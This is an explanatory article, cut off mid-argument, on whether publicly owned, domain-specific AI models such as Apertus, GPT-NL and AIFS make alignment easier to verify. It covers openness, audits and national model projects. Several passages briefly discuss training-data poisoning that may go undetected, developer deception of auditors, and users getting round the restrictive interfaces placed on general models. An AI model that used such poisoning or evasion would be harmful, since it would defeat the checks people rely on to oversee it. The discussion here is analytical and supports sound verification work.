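# Publicly owned, domain-specific AI models: do they make alignment easier to verify?

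## What "publicly owned", "domain-specific" and "verified" mean

An AI model is publicly owned if a public body or a publicly funded non-profit institution controls its weights, training and release. The weights are the numbers a model acquires in training that determine what it does. A domain-specific model is built or adapted for a single field, such as weather, medicine or welfare administration. Governments, public universities and intergovernmental bodies now produce both kinds. One argument supporters make is that public control, published training data and a narrow task let outsiders check a model's alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches the goals and values it ought to serve. Critics answer that these models mostly give up capability and stable funding in return for legitimacy.

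How would a hospital that uses a language model to draft the discharge summaries patients take home find out whether the model serves those patients? *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that, of 2,203 hospitals surveyed, 81% used AI in 2025 and 34% used it to write discharge summaries. Of the hospitals that used it for these summaries, 67% got the tool solely from their electronic records vendor.

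Hospitals check these models less consistently. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that 70.7% of hospitals with such models had evaluated all or most of them for accuracy in 2024, 56.9% had looked for bias, and 58.1% kept monitoring after launch. The share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. These figures mainly concern models that predict risks, which are easier to test than models that generate text.

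In public debate, people often conflate three properties of an AI model: who controls it, what its developer has published about it, and how narrow its task is. None of these implies the others. A company can publish everything about its model while a ministry publishes nothing, and either can build a weather model or a general-purpose chatbot.

### Training a language model

How a model is made affects what an outsider can check. Developers first collect text, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. It lowers the average of −log p(next token | text so far), which reaches zero only if the model gives every actual token a probability of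 one. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, facts and whatever else helps prediction. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of research on general-purpose AI, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The result is a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning improves this by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as requests paired with good answers. Developers who want a medical model can use medical examples at this stage.

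In the next stage, preference training, people or a judge model compare several answers to the same request, and training makes the preferred answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. This stage most directly reflects the developer's view of a good answer. For example, a discharge summary that is blunt about a poor prognosis and one that softens it may both be accurate, and preference training influences which of them the model tends to write. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole training sequence for a publicly run Swiss language model: pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, preference training and, for the smaller of its two versions, a last stage that trains the model towards a published charter of values.

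People at the hospital use the model through a system, which combines one or more models with an interface, filters, web access and links to other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system. Testing one does not necessarily test the other.

### Who controls the model

*Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025), a white paper for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, is the most developed attempt to grade AI projects by how public they are. Its six-level "gradient of publicness" is based on a project's public attributes (whether it is accessible, open and interoperable), public functions (whether it contributes to public goals) and public control (whether the public oversees, funds or produces it).

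| Level | Example | Attributes | Functions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Commercial components with public attributes | PyTorch, a software library that Meta opened | High | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 2. Commercial infrastructure with public attributes and functions | Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data | High | Moderate | Low |
| 3. Public computing infrastructure | The EU's AI Factories | Unclear | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
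| 4. Public provision of components | Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of speech recordings | High | Moderate to high | High |
| 5. Full stack on commercial computers | OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI | High | Moderate to high | Low, at least for computing |
| 6. Full stack on public computers | ALIA, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center | High | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

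The gradient combines control and openness into one ranking, so a higher level does not necessarily mean more public control. OLMo, which a non-profit institute trained on Google's machines, ranks above Common Voice, even though Sieker and colleagues rate control over Common Voice as high. OLMo ranks higher because it is a complete set of data, code and model, while Common Voice is a single component. This ranking is reasonable for a funder deciding where to put money, but less useful to a hospital that wants to know whether any public authority could order a change to the model.

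Funding a model, owning it, operating it and releasing it as a commons are also different things. A government can fund a model without owning it. For example, a start-up that trains on a subsidised supercomputer may keep its weights to itself. Owning a model here means deciding what goes into training and when to release the weights. Operating it means running it day to day. A city can operate a model using weights it downloaded from a company, and a contractor can operate one using weights that belong to the city.

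Advocates disagree about how many of these a public model needs. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a policy group whose proposal the white paper reviews, asks for public funding, ownership and operation together. Sieker and colleagues require public control of the infrastructure but not state ownership, and they list funding among the forms that control can take. Read literally, this might mean that a subsidy is enough. The term "publicly owned" is stricter and excludes models that the state only subsidises.

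*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) distinguishes a commons from an open-access resource, following the economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Anybody may use an open-access resource, and nobody governs it. A commons has a defined community, most of the people affected by its rules can take part in changing them, and its monitors are users or answer to users. By that standard, posting a model's weights online for anyone to download, even under an open licence, makes the model open-access but not a commons. The hospital may use such a model freely and still have no say in what the next version is trained on.

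International bodies have a related category, the digital public good, for open software, data and content that meets certain safeguards and advances development goals. Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report, that no AI system had yet been formally recognized as one. They also pointed out that people may be unable to use an openly licensed model if they lack the computers, data and expertise to run it.

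### What the developer publishes

Openness has parts too. Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), in *Can Open Be Too Open?*, sort language models by three kinds of release:

- Open weights: anyone can download the trained model, run it on their own machines, inspect it and alter it.
- Open data: the developer publishes the training material from every stage, from pretraining text to preference comparisons. A list of sources counts if others could largely rebuild the collection from it, and a developer may hold back a part as long as a large portion is public.
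- Open pipeline: the developer publishes the code and documentation for processing the data, training the model and evaluating it. There is no consensus on whether this must include settings, logs and intermediate versions.

If the hospital has the weights, it can test the model on its own records without sending them to anyone. If it has the training data, it can search for questions from a published medical test, because their presence would make a good score on that test worthless. If it has the pipeline, it can read the rules the developer used to filter the text.

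A developer can release a model's weights, data and pipeline separately. Singapore's SEA-LION v1 came with weights and data but no pipeline, ALIA with weights and pipeline but no data, and Meta's Llama 4 with weights alone. Zingg and colleagues found no notable model with open data or an open pipeline but closed weights. They call a model fully transparent when it has open weights, an open pipeline and all or a large part of its data open. They put Apertus in this category, along with models from Nvidia and Apple.

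ALIA is the clearest reason to treat ownership and openness separately. The white paper puts it at the top of the gradient and credits it with a high standard of transparency. Seventeen months later, Zingg and colleagues, who ask for the data itself or a precise guide to it, class its training data as closed. So a Spanish hospital could run a model that a public institution built on a public supercomputer and still be unable to search the text it was trained on. The same survey lists HyperCLOVA X THINK, a South Korean model built for national independence in AI, as fully closed, so a national purpose doesn't guarantee openness either.

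Xu and colleagues count five kinds of openness. They split the pipeline into code and recipes, and they add values, meaning that the principles behind a model's behaviour are set out in public documents rather than internal policy. This addition is useful because a hospital could have a model's weights, data and code and still not find a plain statement of how the developers meant the model to behave.

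### How narrow the task is

People call three quite different things "domain-specific".

Some models are narrow by construction. A model that takes a patient's age, diagnoses and test results and returns the probability of readmission within thirty days can do nothing else. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why such models suit outside checking. The developers train on past cases with known outcomes and set some aside. An evaluator runs the model on those withheld cases and compares its answers with the ground truth, an independent record of what happened. The test has an obvious target, it can cover the range of inputs the model will meet, and a second evaluator with the same data should get the same result. (It does not show that the target was well chosen. A hospital that hands out follow-up care by predicted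 readmission has decided that readmission stands for need.)

A language model can also be narrow from the start, if its developers train it on one subject only. *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents an extreme case, Mini-Enedina, which handles a standard calculation of how beams bend. It has 37.5 million weights, about one two-hundredth as many as the smaller Apertus, and its developers deliberately left it incompetent at everything else. The paper reports a perplexity of 1.08. Perplexity is the exponential of the average error that pretraining lowers, so 1.08 means the model predicts each next token almost as well as if there were only one to choose from. This shows that the model fits the text of its field very closely, but not that an engineer could rely on its calculations.

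Many specialist language models are instead made by fine-tuning a general model on medical or legal text. Wang and colleagues still consider these general-purpose models, because fine-tuning adjusts the broad internal representation built during pretraining but does not replace it. A hospital that tests a medically fine-tuned model on medical questions has therefore tested only part of what the model can do.

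The last arrangement leaves the model's weights unchanged. A developer puts a general model behind an interface with fixed instructions, a few permitted functions and perhaps a filter, and sells it as a discharge-summary tool. Hospitals also do this themselves. In the survey by Richwine and colleagues, about half of the hospitals using AI reported self-developed AI, which the researchers think mostly means commercial models modified by, for instance, changing the wording of instructions. Because only the surrounding system is domain-specific, anyone who gets round the interface or runs the weights without it can use the general model.

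European law draws a similar line. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out which models fall under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, a model that only transcribes speech or sharpens images is outside those rules even if its training computation meets the indicative threshold, whereas the ability to generate language is a strong sign of generality. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, lists weather modelling as another likely exclusion and criticises the lack of a definition for the key phrase "significant generality". A small medical language model could fall inside or outside the rules.

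Some supporters of public AI favor narrow models for reasons other than verification. An article on the OECD's AI policy site, also titled *Public AI*, recommends small, domain-specific public models because they let limited public money and computing go to specific needs. This argument would hold even if narrow models were no easier to verify.

### Four claims to test

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside inspection of the leading AI companies, defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. It distinguishes this from evaluation, which measures or describes a model and may not test a specific claim. An audit can include both, provided a qualified party works systematically from evidence.

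The value of an audit's verdict depends on what the auditor took on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely on information from the company, and at the highest they can rule out significant deception. The upper two levels are not yet feasible. The scheme is for companies that keep their weights closed, and the researchers say that only part of it carries over to open models. The concern about trust still applies to public developers, because an auditor who relies on a ministry's account of its own model is relying on the developer.

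Four claims about the discharge-summary model would be worth testing.

The first is provenance, meaning that the developer made the model from the stated data and by the stated process. A vendor might say that it used only licensed records, or that no patient of this hospital appears in them. Published data helps, but someone must still show that these particular weights came from it. Zingg and colleagues argue that language models lack the easy check available for open-source software, where a user can rebuild the program and compare it with the released version. Provenance is also weak evidence of quality, because a model with a complete and accurate record of how it was made can still write dangerous summaries.

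The claim about behaviour is that the model does its task acceptably, which has no clear meaning until someone specifies the task, the patients and the tolerable error rate. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026), a review of 17 studies of generative AI in hospital paperwork, found that output could be good on average but still contain consequential errors and need a lot of checking. Because averages can hide such errors, a hospital would want to know how often a summary omits a drug allergy, and whether that happens more often to patients whose notes passed through an interpreter.

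A claim about values is a claim that the model follows stated principles, such as putting a patient's understanding ahead of the hospital's legal caution. It can be false even when every fact in the summary is right. To test it, the verifier needs a text to compare with the model's behaviour, such as a published charter. The test shows only whether the behaviour matches the text. Whether the charter contains the right values, and who had the standing to write it, are political questions that can't be settled by testing the model.

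Persistence is the claim that the other findings stay true after updates and in new uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want findings to expire automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Open weights help with one part of this, because a hospital that keeps its own copy of a model can confirm that the file has not changed, while a customer of a closed service has to rely on the supplier to say so. But the same file can still be put behind a new interface, given different kinds of notes, or used on referral letters that nobody tested it on.

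## Which public models exist and what they publish

Most publicly owned language models in late 2026 are general models for the languages of one country or region. Public bodies have also built models for single fields, especially weather and medicine. In both groups, some developers publish nearly everything and others almost nothing. How much a developer publishes seems to depend less on who owns the model than on whose text or records it was trained on.

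Sizes in the table are numbers of weights, in billions (B).

| Model | Owner | Scope and size | Published | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus and Apertus 1.5 (Switzerland) | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | General; first release 8B and 70B | Weights, data, code | In use; version 1.5 came out in 2026 |
| GPT-NL (Netherlands) | TNO, SURF and the Netherlands Forensic Institute | General, mainly Dutch and English; 26B | Code and the unlicensed part of the data; weights only on request | Selected users; wider roll-out planned for the second half of 2026 |
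| Prelude 9B (EU) | OpenEuroLLM, a consortium | General, European languages; 9B | Weights, code, logs, data for all but the last training phase | Base model out since December 2026 |
| EuroLLM-22B (EU) | Universities, research institutes and two companies | General, all 24 official EU languages; 22B | Weights; its developers call it fully open source | Released |
| Amália (Portugal) | Portuguese government and universities | General, European Portuguese | Weights, data, code | Released; funded to the end of 2027 |
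| ALIA (Spain) | Barcelona Supercomputing Center | General, Spanish and other European languages; 40B | Weights, code | Released |
| Norwegian models | National Library of Norway | General, Norwegian | Weights, with limits on use | Released under terms agreed with the press |
| LLM-jp (Japan) | National Institute of Informatics | General, mainly Japanese and English; up to 172B | Weights, data, code | Released |
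| SEA-LION (Singapore) | AI Singapore | General, Southeast Asian languages | Version 1: weights and data | Later versions adapt other developers' models |
| AIFS | European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts | Weather | Weights, code, most of the data | Daily forecasts since 2025 |
| MeditronFO | EPFL | Medicine, on top of general models | Weights, data, code | Research |
| Foresight (England) | University researchers working inside NHS England | Patient histories | Neither weights nor data | Paused in 2025 |

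Some of these models have owners that are only partly public. EuroLLM comes from six universities and research institutes, along with two companies, Unbabel and Naver Labs. OpenEuroLLM, a separate project despite the similar name, also combines universities, companies and computing centres. The EU co-funds it, and Sedlák's *Evropa má vlastní AI model, vývoj vedli Češi. Je otevřený a zdarma* credits Czech researchers with leading the work on its Prelude model. No single public authority controls either model, so a strict reader might exclude both rows.

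Other models serve a public purpose but belong to companies. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology firm, used European Commission funding to train a 30B model that covers small languages such as Latgalian and Maltese, and anyone may reuse it with credit. South Korea's national programme also subsidises companies. The government chooses company-led consortia and supplies them with computing power. Germany's federally funded Soofi project brings together research institutes and start-ups. In Latin America, Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence coordinates a regional model, Latam-GPT.

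### Apertus: text that anyone can get

Switzerland's two federal technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built Apertus with the national supercomputing centre and trained it on the centre's machine. *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele et al., 2025) describes the first release, which came in two sizes, each with a base model and an instruction-following version. Pretraining used 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, and about 40% of the text was not in English.

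The Apertus team used only openly available text and removed text whose owners had objected to its collection. A website can state its objection in a file called robots.txt, which lists the automated programs that should not collect its pages. Many developers check that file only when they collect the pages. The Apertus team also applied the objections in place in January 2025 to copies of the web from earlier years. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, for instance, the team would also remove its articles from a copy of the web made in 2019. The team also filtered out toxic text and personal information.

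The training method also limits how much training text the model can repeat. Ordinary pretraining corrects the model on every token, so it can memorize passages that recur often. Apertus uses a variant of the "Goldfish" objective, which leaves some tokens out when it computes the error. Because the model gets no correction on those tokens, it has to guess them when it starts to reproduce a passage, and its output tends to diverge from the original. Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that this strongly suppressed word-for-word recall, even of passages the model had been trained on 128 times. This protection is especially useful for a model with open weights, because the developer cannot stop anyone from trying to extract the training text.

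The Swiss team published the weights, copies of the model from intermediate points in training, the training code, the material for the later training stages and the evaluation software. For the pretraining text, it released scripts that rebuild the collection from public sources. Zingg and colleagues accept this as open data, but an outsider has to assemble trillions of tokens before searching them and depends on the original sources staying online.

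One unusual published dataset contains synthetic texts that the team added to pretraining for research on memorisation and data poisoning, an attack in which someone inserts harmful examples into the training data. Because researchers know exactly which texts were added, they can measure what the model retained from them. With most models, they would first have to guess what was in the data.

Apertus 1.5 followed in 2026. According to EPFL's release announcement, it accepts images and audio as well as text, and it reasons and follows instructions better than the first version. The team also released Apertus Mini, a set of 16 compact models for weaker computers. The team made them by distillation, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one, and by quantisation, which stores each weight with less precision.

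All of this is released under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that permits commercial use and modification. A hospital can download Apertus and test it on its own discharge summaries. The canton of Ticino already runs an in-house translation service on Apertus so that sensitive government documents do not pass through a commercial provider. Because the model is open in this way, the developers have no list of users and cannot recall old copies. Hernández-Cano and colleagues warn that the model can still produce false or toxic text, and they call on whoever deploys it to do extensive further alignment and testing for each use.

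### GPT-NL: licensed text and controlled weights

The Dutch project started with a stricter rule about data, but its weights are less open. Its owners are TNO, the national organisation for applied research; SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and research institutes; and the Netherlands Forensic Institute. According to a presentation by GPT-NL (2026), the model has 26 billion weights and a design based on Meta's Llama 3. The developers trained their own weights from scratch on about 1.8 trillion tokens.

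Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright*, a legal blog post, explains how Apertus and GPT-NL read EU copyright law differently. The law's exception for text and data mining lets a developer copy works it can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. Apertus relies on that exception. GPT-NL requires permission through an open licence or a contract, even if the owner has not opted out.

*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) excludes all text under Creative Commons licences that require derivatives to carry the same licence. The team cautiously assumed that a trained model could legally count as a derivative of its training text, in which case one such text could determine the licence of the whole model. The most important loss is Wikipedia. To replace some of it, the team used scripts to turn facts from Wikidata, a free database, into Dutch sentences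 such as "Willem-Alexander has the title Prince of Orange". Phi-4, a Microsoft model, then paraphrased the stiff results.

That last step slightly weakens one of the project's selling points. *GPT‑NL*, TNO's official project page, states that training from scratch keeps the model from inheriting material of unclear origin from existing models. The facts in the paraphrased sentences have a traceable source, but the wording comes from a model whose training data Microsoft has not published.

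Van Oort and colleagues used some web pages for GPT-NL, but only where a permissive licence appeared in the header or footer and the rest of the domain carried no conflicting licence. They wanted no false positives, such as a page that mentions an open licence covering only its icons. The legal blog post also states that GPT-NL uses no crawled web text on principle, which is slightly too strong.

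Openly licensed text alone would not have given the model enough modern Dutch, because much of the text available from the archives is more than a hundred years old. The developers therefore negotiated with NDP Nieuwsmedia, the association of commercial news publishers, for the archives of most major Dutch news outlets. Vels (2025), in *Founder GPT-NL*, puts the publishers' contribution at more than 20 billion tokens. In return, text suppliers receive part of the model's revenue and can join a Content Board that has a say in the model's future. Public institutions also sit on the board. CENL's *KB Becomes Launching Partner of GPT-NL* (2026) reports that the Dutch national library has been a member since 2024 and supplied out-of-copyright writing.

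The GPT-NL team first planned to let content suppliers, such as publishers, join and leave freely, according to TNO's progress report *De ontwikkeling van GPT-NL* (2026). It dropped that plan because every departure would have meant retraining the model and making every user switch to the new version. If a supplier withdraws now, the project either takes measures to keep its content out of the model's output or continues paying it until a new version replaces the old one. The same rules apply to every supplier, and the project publishes them.

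Partly because of these promises, TNO releases the weights under a controlled licence, which lets it know who uses the model and notify those users of changes, for instance after a supplier opts out. The developers have also added technical barriers against extracting the licensed articles. According to Computer Weekly's *Netherlands moves GPT-NL from lab to live* (2026), users get the weights on request at a price meant to cover running costs, as the conditions of the public subsidy require.

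Outsiders can read most of the text used to train GPT-NL. The published corpus contains roughly 523 billion tokens, made up of 36 billion of Dutch, 207 billion of English, 232 billion of computer code and 48 billion of German and Danish. The project's presentation puts the full pretraining collection at about 540 billion tokens, which the model was trained on about three times. If both figures count tokens in the same way, the developers are withholding only 3% or 4% of the text. The withheld share of the Dutch text is over a third, because the project publishes only metadata for the more than 20 billion tokens it licensed from news publishers. This news text is also the part most likely to have shaped how the model writes about Dutch politics and public life.

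The developers are open about their methods too. *System Architecture Document* (De Oliveira Filho, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) describes the training pipeline in 109 public pages, and Privacy First's *GPT-NL* (2026) notes that the project carried out and published a data-protection assessment of the whole system. Most of GPT-NL's data is public and its weights are controlled, which is close to the combination that Zingg and colleagues found in no notable model, though their definition of open data also covers the later training stages.

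A Dutch hospital can search most of GPT-NL's training text without a licence, but it needs one to query the model. This has already affected public debate about the model. By June 2026, according to Wolters Kluwer, nobody with access had described its performance on the record. Edwin Rijgersberg, who had led the project at the Forensic Institute until September 2025, based his assessment on benchmark results that TNO had published in a technical document. Those results predate the model's instruction training and may be out of date. For Apertus, the blog could take most of the scores from a public leaderboard, and anyone who doubts them can rerun the tests.

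Access to GPT-NL may widen. Digital Government's *GPT-NL preparing for next phase* (2026) describes a plan to serve public bodies first and commercial users later. TNO's progress report scheduled the broader roll-out for the second half of 2026, and independent researchers have to wait for it. The same report says GPT-NL will stay in public hands because TNO can never become an American company. TNO's venture arm presents the model under the heading "Invest in the future of AI". Outside investment would not necessarily end public control, but it could give another party a say in the terms of release.

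### Other combinations

Norway's arrangement shows that a developer can license newspapers and still release model weights publicly. In December 2025 the government, through the National Library of Norway, agreed with the country's media businesses on access to copyrighted press material for training and publicly releasing Norwegian models. The cutoff for that material is tied to each model's publication date, so later models can use later articles. In return, the licence restricts how people may use the models, adding these limits to terms adapted from Apache 2.0. The Dutch project therefore chose to give out weights one user at a time, though this may have been the only option that the Dutch publishers and funders would have accepted.

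OpenEuroLLM's Prelude is a base model with just over nine billion weights, and its developers have published an unusually full record of its training. The consortium's announcement, OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, links to the weights, code, settings, training logs and evaluation scores, all under Apache 2.0. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) dates the announcement to 2 December. About 80% of the training mix is English, mathematics and code, and the rest is in some 35 other languages.

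The release includes intermediate checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. OpenEuroLLM's overview page lists about 8.39 million tokens per training step and a checkpoint every 2,400 steps. That is about one checkpoint for every 20 billion tokens, in a run of roughly 10 trillion. A researcher who finds a strange behaviour in the finished model can use the checkpoints to narrow down when it appeared, then look up what the model was training on at the time.

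The consortium has not yet published the data for the last training phase, known as annealing, and says it is still packaging it. In this phase the adjustments to the weights shrink towards zero, and developers commonly switch to a more selective mix of text. The missing data may have influenced the model more per token than the data from the longer training before it.

Prelude also has little alignment to check yet. Outsiders can study how it learned, but nobody has tried to make it serve a stated set of values. The consortium has not trained it to follow instructions, hold a conversation or refuse a request, and advises against using it as a chatbot without further work. A version with that training is due within weeks.

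The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* reports that Amália's weights, datasets and code are available under an open licence, and that the government plans to use the model in citizen services and in decision support for the navy. The article presents openness as partly a practical matter, because a state that relies on a model for such work will want to be able to audit it. The training data for Spain's ALIA is closed, so an auditor has less to examine.

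### Models for one field

Nine of the twelve entries in the table are general language models. The other three each cover a single field but otherwise have little in common. AIFS, the weather model of an intergovernmental forecasting centre, is narrow by design and largely open. MeditronFO, EPFL's medical project, is also open and builds on several general models, including Apertus. Foresight was trained on the health records of people in England and has always been kept inside the secure environment that holds them.

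AIFS is therefore the only model that is public, open and narrow in the strict sense. MeditronFO qualifies only if a general model with extra medical training counts as narrow, and Wang and colleagues would say it doesn't.

The Genesis Mission, set up by presidential order in November 2025, might add American models to the list. Under it, the Department of Energy is to train scientific models on federal datasets. Each model it produces will need its own entry for weights, data and code.

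The table can list only systems that somebody has announced, so its two open models out of three don't show that specialised public models are usually open. A benefits agency that scores applicants for fraud has little reason to publicise its model. According to TNO's progress report, the Netherlands Forensic Institute already uses AI models to work through terabytes of evidence and is now fine-tuning GPT-NL on forensic data. Such a model is public and specialised, but the institute could hardly post the evidence online. The table may also miss some open models, since research agencies publish small scientific models that attract no attention outside their field. A full count would probably find more open and more closed models, but it is hard to say in what proportion.

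The kind of data involved probably explains much of this. A weather centre can release its records along with its model because nobody holds copyright in air pressure measurements, and publishing them exposes no one's private life. Newspaper articles have owners who can ask for conditions, as they did in the Netherlands and Norway. Patient records are even harder to publish, because payment and a licence do not remove the duty of confidentiality. A public hospital that trained a narrow model on its own discharge summaries would control the model completely but could publish very little of its training data. It might also have to withhold the weights, since a model can memorise the records it was trained on.

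## Four views of what public models achieve

Whether a model that a public hospital controls but can barely publish is any better than a software vendor's tool depends on what one expects public control, openness and narrow scope to achieve. Advocates of public AI think that public control and open release let anyone inspect a model without asking permission. Some AI safety researchers rely on narrow scope and say little about who should own the model. A group of security researchers doubts that even complete publication removes the need to trust the developer. Some of the people behind national models mainly want independence from foreign suppliers and see easier checking as a bonus.

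### Inspection as a right

In *How Artificial Intelligence Can Aid Democracy* (2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the data scientist Nathan Sanders made an early case for public AI. They proposed a "public option", a language model that the government develops and all citizens can use, and compared it to a public health plan that competes with private insurers. They objected that companies decide which viewpoints a chatbot favours and which topics it avoids, while everyone else has to take the companies' word for how they made those decisions.

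Put as an argument, the case has four premises:

1. Developers make choices that affect everyone who relies on a model, such as what to train it on and whose interests its answers should serve.
2. A company decides how much outsiders may learn about those choices, and it can withdraw access it has already given.
3. In a democracy, a public body answers to voters, and whoever funds it can make openness and audit access a condition of the money.
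4. Once the weights, data and code are public, anyone can examine them without further permission.

Advocates conclude that outsiders have a right to inspect a publicly controlled, open model, but can inspect a company's model only if the company allows it.

*If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detail on the second premise. When auditors test a model through a company's online service, the company may monitor their use and revoke their access. Auditors often can't tell which version they are testing, or whether it behaves the same way for ordinary customers. Companies that release weights can also stop doing so. Tan and colleagues cite reports that Llama 4 will be Meta's last Llama model, as the company turns to closed ones.

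The third premise combines a claim about incentives with a claim about powers. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders emphasise incentives, since a public developer has no shareholders to satisfy and voters can remove the politicians responsible for it. Tan and colleagues emphasise a funder's powers to require audit access, to require the developer to keep numbered versions of the model, and to separate the body that runs the computers from the one under evaluation. They think these powers could make the top two of Brundage and colleagues' four levels of audit assurance a normal expectation. That is optimistic, because Brundage and colleagues consider those two levels not yet feasible for anyone.

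In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) ask the EU to fund a family of permanently open, democratically governed models. They want the data to be open too "wherever possible", which leaves room for exceptions such as patient records. The Mozilla Foundation, a non-profit, is more concerned with uses of AI that companies neglect. Its study lists examples such as detecting illegal mining, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good*.

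Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that the state needs to own the model. A government can attach conditions to any money it spends, including subsidies to companies and payments for their software. Schneier and Sanders themselves want governments to refuse to buy from vendors who ignore trustworthy-AI principles. Ownership could add the power to change or stop a model when no contract provides for it.

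Public developers don't always give the public that power. *Rewiring Democracy Now* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) calls Apertus the most advanced public model in the world, but reports that its scientists keep the project largely independent of Swiss political institutions because they don't want to give up decisions about it. Citizens therefore have less say over Apertus than they might expect to have over a public water company. A Swiss hospital can inspect Apertus because of its open licence, and it could inspect a private company's model released under the same licence.

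In *Trustworthy AI Means Public AI* (Schneier on Security, 2023), Schneier grants that someone could poison a model in a way that even a reader of the training data would miss. The security researchers discussed below use the same point to question open models. Schneier takes it as a reason to care more about who the developer is and what motives they might have for planting something.

Two developments should change these advocates' minds. One is a run of public AI projects that proved as secretive as companies, or that served whichever interest had captured them. Tan and colleagues call capture a valid concern, but cite public or shared institutions that they think have avoided it, including the physics laboratory CERN. The other is a law that gave outsiders equally good access to private models. The third premise would then add little to the argument, although Schneier and Sanders might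 still object to private models in government, because they think democracies should not use secret, proprietary technology in civic decisions.

### Narrow scope instead of public ownership

The case for narrow scope comes from three works on AI safety in general. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a future in which many bounded systems together do whatever a single general agent could. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argued for powerful tools instead of autonomous general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, describes how a developer might prove that an AI system meets a safety requirement.

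Applied to public models, their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. To check a model's behaviour, a verifier needs a statement of the task and of what counts as failure.
2. People can write such a statement for a bounded task, but not for an assistant that will answer anything.
3. If a system can act only within its task, it can do only limited harm when the check misses something.
4. None of this depends on who owns the system.

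On this view, it is narrow scope that makes alignment verifiable, and a public body that builds a general chatbot has gained little.

Narrowness means different things in the three works. Each of Drexler's services does a bounded task with bounded resources in a bounded time. One service might design a machine part while others, developed separately, look for faults in the design. He allows them broad knowledge, since a translation system may need to know a lot about the world to translate well, and that knowledge does not widen its task. A general model behind a restrictive interface could therefore count as narrow for Drexler, as long as the restrictions hold.

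Aguirre worries about systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts how proteins fold may be far better than any human at that job without being autonomous or general. He proposes limits on the computing power used to train and run the largest systems, and the strictest legal liability for systems with all three properties. Governments have a large role in his plan, but mainly as regulators.

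Dalrymple and colleagues come closest to verification in the strict sense. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification within that world model. Where certainty is out of reach, the proof can instead set a limit on risk:

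P(specification violated | world model, AI system) ≤ ε

Here ε is a small number, such as one in a million. Anyone can check such a proof without trusting the developer, but the guarantee is only as good as the world model. Engineers have usable equations for how a drug's concentration in the blood changes when a pump delivers it into a vein, but nobody has equations for what a worried patient will understand from a discharge summary. The framework doesn't require a narrow system, but its parts are easiest to supply in narrow domains.

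The fourth premise is the weakest, partly because none of the three works sets out to compare public with private owners. Someone has to choose the target a narrow model is tested against, such as readmission as a stand-in for need, and the people affected might reasonably want a say in that choice. Someone also has to record what happened and let outsiders see the record. In weather and medicine, a public body often does this, even when a company owns the model.

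Evidence that training a model for one field does not confine it to that field would undermine the third premise. Wang, Selbst and colleagues already give some reason to doubt the premise, because they classify a general model fine-tuned on medical text as general-purpose. Drexler could reply that he relies on limits to the task and not to the training, but then evidence that users or attackers easily get round those limits would count against him too. Repeated failure to write accurate world models for anything more complicated than a simple machine would damage the case made by Dalrymple and colleagues. Aguirre might relax his position if someone found a dependable way to control a system that was at once autonomous, general and highly capable.

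### Trust that publication does not remove

Zingg and three colleagues at ETH Zurich, one of the two universities that built Apertus, are sceptical about openness. In October 2026, they disputed a common analogy between open models and open-source software. Programmers say that with enough independent reviewers, someone will spot every bug, and supporters of open models often expect publishing a model to expose its flaws in the same way.

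The researchers' argument has four premises:

1. Openness can replace trust in the developer only if users can confirm that the published material produced the model, or can tell from that material how the model will behave.
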